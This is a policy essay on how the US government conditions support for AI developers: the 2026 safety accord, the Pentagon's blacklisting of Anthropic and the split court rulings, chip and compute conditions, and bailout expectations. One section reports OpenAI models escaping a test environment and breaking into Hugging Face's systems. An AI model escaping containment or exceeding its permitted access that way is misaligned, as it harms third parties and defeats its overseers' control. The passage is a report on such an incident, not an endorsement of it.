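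Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls the accord's loophole "giant" and asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter requirements, but her concern is still valid because auditors have a reason to avoid displeasing a company that can choose and replace them.

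The federal government is still setting up its oversight of AI. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and appointed Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, around the start of February 2027. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

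The accord does not make any state support depend on the promises. Trump supported the rapid construction of data centres when he announced the accord, but a company that never hires an auditor would not lose that support under its terms. This makes the promises much harder to enforce than a condition on a grant or a licence.

Supporters can answer that six competitors accepted the same duties at once, so none falls behind the others by acting first. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called that "a significant positive step". The companies could also start without waiting for Congress, although, according to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws". Because the deadlines are public, outsiders can see whether each company has hired an auditor, even if they can't judge the audit.

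### OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about two months before OpenAI signed the accord, several of its models got out of a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and OpenAI believed the environment was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame human failures, including inadequate isolation of the test environment, and object to reports that the models had "gone rogue".

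It is not known whether OpenAI lost any federal contract, licence or other support as a result. Woodward and Rogoyski mention no such loss in their account of the attack, but they were writing about containment and access to models, so the omission is not evidence that OpenAI escaped a penalty. OpenAI took part in the White House events of September and December, which shows only that the administration still dealt with it. Some penalties might also stay secret. The Commerce Department does not publish is-informed letters, and the public learned of Anthropic's because the company announced it.

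The Commerce Department's main tool, the export licence, controls who may use a model, but OpenAI's models carried out the intrusion during the company's own tests. Even if the government acted against Anthropic over a potential danger and the department took no action against OpenAI after a real intrusion, that would be weak evidence of favouritism. Decisions by agencies that buy OpenAI's services would be better evidence, because those agencies could have suspended or renewed their contracts after July regardless of the export rules.

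## Military contracts with AI developers

The US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, buys AI models from several competing companies. In July 2025 it had agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Less than eight months later, after a disagreement about contract terms, it excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. By contrast, large defence contractors in the 1990s rarely lost federal work, even after courts convicted them of crimes.

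### What the 2025 agreements required

Anthropic's two-year agreement covered work to bring AI into use across the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department could spend up to $200 million under the agreement.

The known requirements for Anthropic mostly concerned security. The company went through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance, and in June 2025 it gained the highest federal cloud-security certification for unclassified work. The department and its cloud providers also tested each new Claude model before anyone used it in operations, and Anthropic did not supervise the tests.

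Anthropic, the supplier, set conditions on how the US government could use Claude for military purposes. Its policy for defence customers allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

Anthropic could credibly insist on those conditions because the agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, a tiny part of its revenue. It also said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

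### How the negotiations failed

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

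On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract. The department also learned that an Anthropic executive, talking to one of the department's software vendors, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that, according to press accounts in the court record, the operation was the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro that month. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use, but officials had begun to doubt whether they could depend on the company.

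Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but said that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats imply different things about whether the department could replace Claude, since it would not need to compel Anthropic to supply a model that it could easily replace.

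Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some other agencies. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. The formal designations, under two laws, followed on 3 March.

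The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" (reproduced in thezvi's blog post *Anthropic vs. DoW #6*). The only change Michael still required was to replace "only as permitted under" with "in accordance with" in the draft contract.

The department could have stopped buying Claude without any designation. The wider measures made it much more expensive for Anthropic to refuse. The company estimated that these measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the maximum annual revenue it could expect from the original agreement.

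### Why the two courts reached different results

Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Challenges under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the other designation and the orders by Trump and Hegseth in a district court in San Francisco, as Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains.

| | District court | D.C. Circuit |
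|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, add malicious functions or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add malicious functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by 2–1 (25 September 2026) |
| Retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
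| Missed procedural steps | Serious | Harmless |

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, held that the statute before her concerns covert acts by hostile parties, and that Anthropic was not an adversary because it had stated its limits openly. The D.C. Circuit considered a different law, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that a supplier's motive does not matter under it. He considered it a "certainty" that Anthropic manipulates how its product works, even if "with noble intentions", because it deliberately trains Claude to refuse certain tasks.

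The majority accepted that the San Francisco statute might require a bad motive, so the two interpretations are compatible. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought both laws required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). At the May hearing, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Law&Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

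The majority's interpretation is so broad that it could cover most of the department's AI suppliers, since developers commonly train their models to refuse some requests. As another safeguard, the law requires the secretary to find that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority accepted his finding, while Lin found no sign in her case that the department had considered any alternative.

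The courts disagreed about retaliation, and differences between the laws don't explain why. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising them, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that the department excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. They may have disagreed partly because they reviewed different actions. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the department's own supply chain, for which an ordinary commercial motive is easier to believe. Lin also reviewed Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which Hegseth had announced in a post attacking the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". But Lin found the department's formal designation retaliatory too, so the courts did disagree about much the same conduct.

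On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition argues that the ruling turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November because it saw no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

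### Reliability and control

The government's case begins with the claim that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how the military fights, as the America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues. A supplier that can withhold or restrict a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it means no harm. Elected governments already limit surveillance and autonomous weapons by law, so on this view a company should not add limits of its own.

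Officials also worried that Claude might refuse a task during an operation. The majority took this seriously, describing the "deeply sobering prospect" of models that shut down unexpectedly and cause missions to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Claude's restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing work for government users. Michael also testified that Anthropic's leaders told officials at a December 2025 meeting that they would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. If he is right, the department had good reason to fear a delay at a critical moment.

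Anthropic's reply is strongest on the technical facts. The company cannot see the department's prompts, and it cannot change or switch off a model once the military has deployed it. The two limits were contract terms, and the company had no technical means to enforce them. In March Michael claimed that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but in his next declaration, a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk that the company might tamper with future versions. The known refusals also seem less alarming on closer inspection. The main example involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the standard commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

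The evidence of retaliation is also substantial. The department had given Anthropic high security clearances while the same limits were in force. Michael's four-page memo justifying the designation was dated the first business day after Hegseth announced the decision. It cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department's rules required a risk assessment from the intelligence under secretary, but Michael, Anthropic's counterpart in the negotiations, provided it instead.

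A contract clause does not change how a model behaves, which is a further problem for the government's case. If the danger was that Claude's training would make it refuse orders, that danger would have remained even if Anthropic had signed the "all lawful uses" clause. The department could answer that a supplier which accepts the clause also accepts a duty to fix refusals, as Anthropic did for the disease-control agency. That would justify choosing another supplier, but it is a much weaker justification for Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised that order.

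A ruling against the government would not force it to buy Claude. Lin's judgment lets the department choose any supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. She objected to punishing the company beyond that, which could discourage other developers from discussing the dangers of their own products. Trade associations of government contractors told her their members feared similar treatment.

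### Claude and Mythos after the exclusion

The military kept using Claude for some time after the talks collapsed, including to support operations in the war with Iran, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This is consistent with a phase-out, since removing a model from military systems takes time, but it also means the department relied on Claude in wartime after calling its maker an unacceptable national security threat.

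Lin temporarily blocked the wider measures on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation because it did not want to manage the military's AI supplies during a war. It weighed that concern against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

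The department had set itself a deadline of 30 September to end all activities involving Anthropic. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that contractors do not have to remove Anthropic's products unless a contracting officer instructs them in writing. By mid-October the department still had not posted the formal exclusion order it needed to apply the ban broadly, according to Steptoe.

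On 20 November a CNBC interviewer asked Michael whether the Pentagon was still using Claude. He answered, "Not for sort of war activities, not for our supply chain activities", which does not rule out other uses. He also complained that Anthropic prohibited weapons development and battlefield management. That complaint is hard to reconcile with the record of the negotiations, in which Anthropic kept only two restrictions, and with RedState's report that the company had permitted weapons development.

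Officials meanwhile wanted Anthropic's Mythos model. Anthropic announced a programme to use Mythos for cyber defence on 7 April, five weeks after the designations, and ten days later Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun to deploy the model. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment".

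Lin treated this interest as evidence that officials did not fear sabotage. A more charitable explanation is that finding and repairing software flaws doesn't involve autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, so the disputed limits would rarely matter. But an agency that feared Anthropic might secretly tamper with a new model would be particularly reluctant to let the company's software examine its most sensitive systems.

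### The other suppliers and the record of Grok

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as the talks with Anthropic were ending. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. If the layer can block requests, the department accepted a risk from OpenAI similar to the one it attributed to Anthropic. But if OpenAI also accepted the "any lawful use" clause, as Hegseth's January order required, it conceded that the government decides what the military may do, which Anthropic had refused to do.

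The department made further agreements with xAI, Google and other developers in May 2026, while Anthropic remained excluded. Hegseth's order applies to any contract for AI services, so these agreements should permit all lawful uses too. The order stops suppliers from adding their own limits on lawful use, but does not itself prevent the department from requiring safety tests.

Publicised failures do not seem to have kept xAI from receiving these awards. In July 2025 its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Adolf Hitler, days before the Pentagon announced the company's $200 million agreement. In January 2026 users were creating sexualised images of real people with Grok, and regulators in several countries objected. That month Hegseth announced that the military would use Grok on its networks. The department may have chosen xAI before the first incident, and it could have required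 extra tests without announcing them. A version for government users might also behave differently from the public chatbot.

The government did not make the same allowance for Claude. It repeatedly cited the refusals at the disease-control agency against Anthropic, although they too came from a commercial version. Officials could reply that a refusal may stop a military operation, whereas an offensive answer usually will not. That standard is coherent for a weapon or a targeting system but less convincing for a tool that staff use to summarise intelligence or draft advice, because the lack of control that produces offensive answers could also produce false or biased ones.

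The known safety conditions in Anthropic's case were security approvals and tests before deployment. It is less clear what suppliers must do if a model fails later. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, which suggests that at least some legislators consider the current arrangements inadequate.

### How much the alternatives mattered

The dispute fits the row of the earlier credibility table where the recipient is important but the government has a good alternative. Hegseth made the same argument when he told Amodei about the department's other vendors.

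The six-month phase-out also helped, because a poor alternative can become a good one in that time. A department that can't do without a supplier in February may be able to exclude it by September if the supplier keeps working in the meantime. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the transition.

Claude and Mythos allow a rough version of the test suggested earlier for defence contractors, which compares how a government treats different products from the same firm. Officials excluded Claude from work that other companies' models could do, but sought access to Mythos, which Anthropic considered better than any other model at finding software flaws. This supports the idea that leniency depends more on whether substitutes are available than on the firm's overall importance. The comparison is imperfect because several of the agencies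 interested in Mythos were civilian, and the White House may have overruled the Pentagon.

Competition between suppliers gives the government this power only if the suppliers disagree about the terms. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in both courts, although their employers were competing for the same contracts. If the other leading developers adopted Anthropic's two limits, the department would have to accept those limits, try to compel a company to supply it, or use a less capable model.

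## Public computing power and finance for AI developers

Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms partly because the contract was small. Chips, electricity and borrowed money matter much more to a frontier developer, and governments can help provide all three. Governments could attach safety conditions to that help, but the conditions would have little effect if developers became too important to cut off.

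### Chips in return for safety duties

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that governments let a company accumulate large numbers of the most advanced chips only if it accepts certain duties. These duties would cover training runs, the months-long computations that produce a new model, above an initial threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. Belfield uses the size of a training run as a stand-in for danger because governments often learn what a model can do only after the developer has trained it.

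| First duty | Later duty | Who checks | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify the government before a large training run | Show that the risks are acceptable, and eventually get approval | Independent assessors, then a regulator | The run does not start, or officials halt it |
| Describe the protection against theft and sabotage | Meet set security levels, the highest of which should stop foreign states | The government | Loss of access to chips, the general penalty |
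| Report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs | Accept usage reports, audits and inspections | Auditors, partly by remote tests | Officials halt the run and may penalise the developer and the data centre |
| Share the results of safety tests | Allow independent tests, and get approval before release | Government AI safety institutes and a regulator | More tests or safeguards before release |

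An auditor could look for secret training runs by sending a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared run might respond late. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

Belfield would extend the scheme abroad through an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Chip-producing countries would refuse to export large quantities of the best chips to any country that did not meet the agency's standards. Stockpiling chips would give a country little protection, because each generation is soon out of date. Supplying chips therefore has an advantage over a grant like Intel's, since a government can withhold the next generation long after a developer has received the previous one.

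The threat to withhold chips would be most credible against one developer among several, because its rivals would take the chips and so the government would lose little. But if only one developer could supply something the government needed, withholding chips would also slow work on the next version of it.

Belfield acknowledges that the scheme depends on advanced AI continuing to need enormous computing power. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years. Belfield expects governments to raise the threshold over time to cover only a few systems, but Barnett argues that they may have to lower it as smaller runs become dangerous. A lower threshold would cover many smaller companies,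 and a ban on buying more chips would matter little to a developer that needs few.

### Conditions on federal land and public compute

The US government briefly had a scheme that resembled part of this one. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land for AI data centres. Developers would have to pay the full cost, arrange enough new clean power, and evaluate the national security implications of the models they built there. President Trump revoked the order that July. His replacement order offered large data-centre projects faster permits, federal sites and possible loans or loan guarantees, but had no similar requirement to evaluate models.

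Trump had already repealed Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which contained several of the reporting duties that Belfield wanted to build on. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describes the repeal as a rollback of Biden's conditions. The administration's best answer is that the country needs data centres quickly to stay ahead of China, and each extra condition could delay them.

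Federal land is still valuable enough to AI developers that the government can attach conditions to its use. The Japanese investor SoftBank is developing a 10-gigawatt data-centre campus at a former uranium-enrichment site in Ohio, where federal ownership should help it avoid permitting delays and local opposition. The US government controls the electricity, and Japan is paying for the power project under a trade agreement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is helping decide which companies will get the power, according to Mint's *A $250 billion AI boost?*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. In July 2026 OpenAI was the leading contender, but Anthropic, Microsoft and Google had also talked to Lutnick about the site.

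With four possible tenants, the government could credibly turn away one that rejected safety duties. It would have less leverage once a tenant had moved in. However, the first phase, due in 2028, would supply only about 800 megawatts, or 8% of the total, so the government could make each later block of power conditional on the tenant's record. It is unclear whether Lutnick will ask for any safety duties.

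The UK AI Research Resource offers computing time directly, as would the EU's planned AI gigafactories. Conditions on the use of a public machine are easy to enforce, because the operator can close the account of anyone who breaks the rules. But these machines are small by the standards of the leading developers. Isambard-AI, one of the British supercomputers, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. The EU announced a €20 billion programme for gigafactories with about 100,000 chips each, according to the AI Now Institute. If each chip and its share of the cooling draws 2 kilowatts, a gigafactory would need 200 megawatts, which is a quarter of the power for the Ohio campus's first phase and a fiftieth of the power for the whole campus. The Ohio project could cost more than $500 billion.

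A gigafactory would still matter to a European start-up. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so one site might be enough for a single run if it did little else. The start-up could be in the position of the recipient in the earlier example, which accepted conditions costing 5 to keep support worth 20. A leading developer with its own data centres might value the same access at only 2, and would then refuse the conditions even if enforcement were certain. Conditions on public supercomputers therefore mostly bind universities and small companies, which are the least likely to train the most dangerous models.

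Governments could gain more leverage by building on the same scale as the companies. Belfield considers a joint project in which the United States, its allies and the leading companies would train frontier models together on shared clusters. He ranks it above purely private or national projects on criteria including safety and legitimacy, but last on feasibility. The computing cluster for a leading model in 2030 could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The closest precedent he gives is the F-35 programme, which he concedes is notorious for running late and over budget.

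### A federal backstop for OpenAI

Governments can also help developers borrow by guaranteeing their loans, which means promising to repay the lenders if the developer can't. A guarantee may cost the government nothing for years, but it lowers the developer's interest rate from the start.

Even if the government has promised nothing, the expectation of a guarantee can lower a developer's borrowing costs. Suppose lenders think that a developer has a 5% chance of defaulting each year, and that they would lose half their money if it did. They will charge about 2.5% a year for the risk. If they also think there is a 60% chance that the government would repay them in full, the charge falls to 1%. On $100 billion of debt, the developer saves $1.5 billion a year.

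In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a "federal backstop" in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout, and Sam Altman backed away from the idea. Leicht, in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, argues that OpenAI probably wanted the impression that a bailout would come more than an actual bailout. That impression reassures investors and makes politicians more reluctant to withdraw other help, such as faster permits. In his view, Friar damaged that impression by being explicit, because the White House then had to commit itself against a rescue.

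Sacks gave up nothing by refusing support at the time, so his refusal is weak evidence of what a government would do if OpenAI were about to collapse. He reasoned that the country needs AI but not OpenAI in particular. This matches the case in the earlier test of credibility where the government has a good alternative to an important recipient and withholds support. Leicht doubts that the alternatives would survive, because OpenAI's failure could frighten investors away from the whole industry. If the value of the best alternative fell from 55 to 15 as a result, the government in the earlier example would provide support.

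Private finance could tie the companies together more closely. In July 2026 Nvidia was in talks to guarantee about $250 billion of lease payments and construction debt so that OpenAI could rent the Ohio campus. A separate arrangement to finance the chips could be worth another $350 billion, according to Mint. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*, reports that critics call the structure circular because Nvidia would be supporting a customer that buys its chips.

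Taxpayers would not be liable for Nvidia's guarantee. But if OpenAI failed, the losses would spread to Nvidia and perhaps to SoftBank, and the power project that Japan is paying for would lose its main customer. Cutting off OpenAI's electricity after it breached a safety condition could do the same damage. The guarantee would therefore make threats to punish OpenAI, or to let it fail, less credible.

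### The argument that developers are too important to fail

Leicht thinks several things would push a government towards a rescue. A president who takes credit for a stock market rising on hopes for AI would not want it to crash. OpenAI's many business partners, including foreign governments, might lobby on its behalf. American leadership in AI also has economic and strategic value.

Leicht still considers a bailout unlikely. Governments have usually rescued companies to save jobs or something that the country needed. American carmakers employed many voters in Michigan when Washington saved them in 2008–2009, and Lockheed was essential to military production when it got help in 1971. OpenAI has comparatively few employees, mostly in California, a state that matters less in elections. Much of the planned spending on AI has not happened yet, and other companies could use the data centres that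 already exist. A rescue would also be unpopular. Leicht argues, too, that a collapse would make people doubt the industry's strategic value, much of which rests on promises about future progress.

This last argument looks weaker than it did in 2025, because the officials who sought access to Anthropic's Mythos in 2026 wanted it for what it could already do. The point about reusing data centres is stronger, because a government can keep the buildings and chips in use without bailing out the company's owners.

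The AI Now Institute (2025) thinks the rescue has already begun. It lists fast-tracked infrastructure, guaranteed contracts and exemptions from regulation, which it calls "a taxpayer-funded insurance policy". The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) similarly argues that government purchases and the movement of AI investors into federal jobs create a sense that AI is "too strategic to fail". This help has value, but a faster permit lowers a company's costs without covering its losses, so it protects lenders much less than insurance would. Anthropic's experience in February 2026 also showed that contracts were not guaranteed for every company.

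In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders propose that, if the companies failed, the government should run their research like a national laboratory and their data centres like a public utility. Executives and investors would get no payout. South Korea did something similar when it moved Shinjin's car business to a new owner. If investors believed the government would follow this plan, they would have no reason to lend cheaply in the hope of a rescue.

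However, AI researchers, unlike a car factory, can leave when the company changes owner. Schneier and Sanders would align pay with the civil service and accept that some employees would go. They also point out that models lose their value within months, so the government would have to keep paying for new ones. If too many researchers left, the government could be left with the computers but little of the expertise that had made the company worth saving.

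### The levers a government keeps

Some analysts expect the US government to control AI developers without owning them, which they call "soft nationalization". Full public ownership would be very difficult because companies such as Google and Microsoft are each worth more than $1 trillion and have built AI into the rest of their business. Instead, Washington would add controls as its security concerns grew. It might begin with inspections and officials stationed at the companies, then require developers to get approval for customers or large training runs, and eventually put its own representatives on company boards.

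Events in 2026 support much of this prediction. Officials required a licence for two of Anthropic's models, influenced who could use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and excluded Anthropic from military supply chains. The AI Now Institute also notes that strategic importance can cost a company money, since export controls closed off markets that Nvidia and Oracle wanted.

But a government that can control a developer may be unwilling to enforce safety conditions. The Pentagon used its power to demand fewer limits on the use of Claude. A government could also rescue a developer while controlling it, as it might a failing railway, so soft nationalization doesn't refute the claim that developers are too important to fail. It is better evidence that their importance doesn't stop a government from disciplining them, at least while it can turn to a competitor.

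### Developers' influence on the rules

A developer with enough influence might prevent a government from writing strict conditions. *The Closing Window* lists company influence as one of fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this belief rests on three false assumptions and survives because it suits companies and politicians.

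| Claim | Who makes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' economic and political power will grow | Barnett | Investment is growing fast, but Anthropic's size did not protect it in 2026 |
| Their leaders will resist restraint because they believe in AI and expect to profit | Barnett | Mostly an inference about the kind of person who leads such a company |
| Companies lobby against regulation | Barnett and Abiri | Good, including the companies' own submissions to the government |
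| Companies may use AI to sway public opinion | Barnett | Experiments on persuasion, and one reported case of a company apparently funding an AI-generated news site against critics |
| Talk of a race with China leads governments to drop safety rules | Abiri | Politicians give this reason, but the companies' part in persuading them is uncertain |
| A lead gained by deregulating does not last | Abiri | The gap between US and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months |
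| Well-designed rules do not slow innovation much | Abiri | Mostly research on environmental rules |
| Deregulation makes a country less secure | Abiri | Mostly reasoning about future threats |

The evidence on lobbying is the strongest. In 2025 submissions to the Trump administration, OpenAI argued that state AI laws could "undermine" national security, and Google called for federal rules to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic wanted officials to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment, but it also requested more oversight, asking them to build "robust capabilities to rapidly assess any powerful AI system". It later accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, so Barnett's claim about company leaders fits some of them better than others.

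The lobbying's effect on policy is harder to establish. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said was necessary to beat China, but the ban did not become law. Abiri also writes that China dropped a plan for blanket licensing of generative AI in 2023 but kept its security assessments and strict content rules. American companies' lobbying can't explain that decision. Governments may relax their rules because they fear falling behind, regardless of lobbying.

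Abiri's claim that technological leads are short is also a problem for his own side. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months, strict American rules will not keep its dangerous abilities out of the world for long. His best reply is that some rules protect a country regardless of who built the model. For example, a laboratory that screens orders for synthetic DNA can stop a would-be terrorist who used a Chinese model as easily as one who used an American model.

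Barnett considers company influence reversible but society's dependence on AI harder to reverse, because restraint becomes more disruptive as businesses, armies and ordinary people come to rely on the technology. The Pentagon's six-month phase-out of Claude is a small example. Barnett proposes restricting the training of new models while letting people keep using existing ones that are not catastrophically dangerous. Applied to a single developer, this would be a partial cut. In June 2026 the government's order led Anthropic to switch off two models that its customers were already using. Blocking the company's next training run instead would not have affected those customers, so a government could sustain that penalty for much longer.
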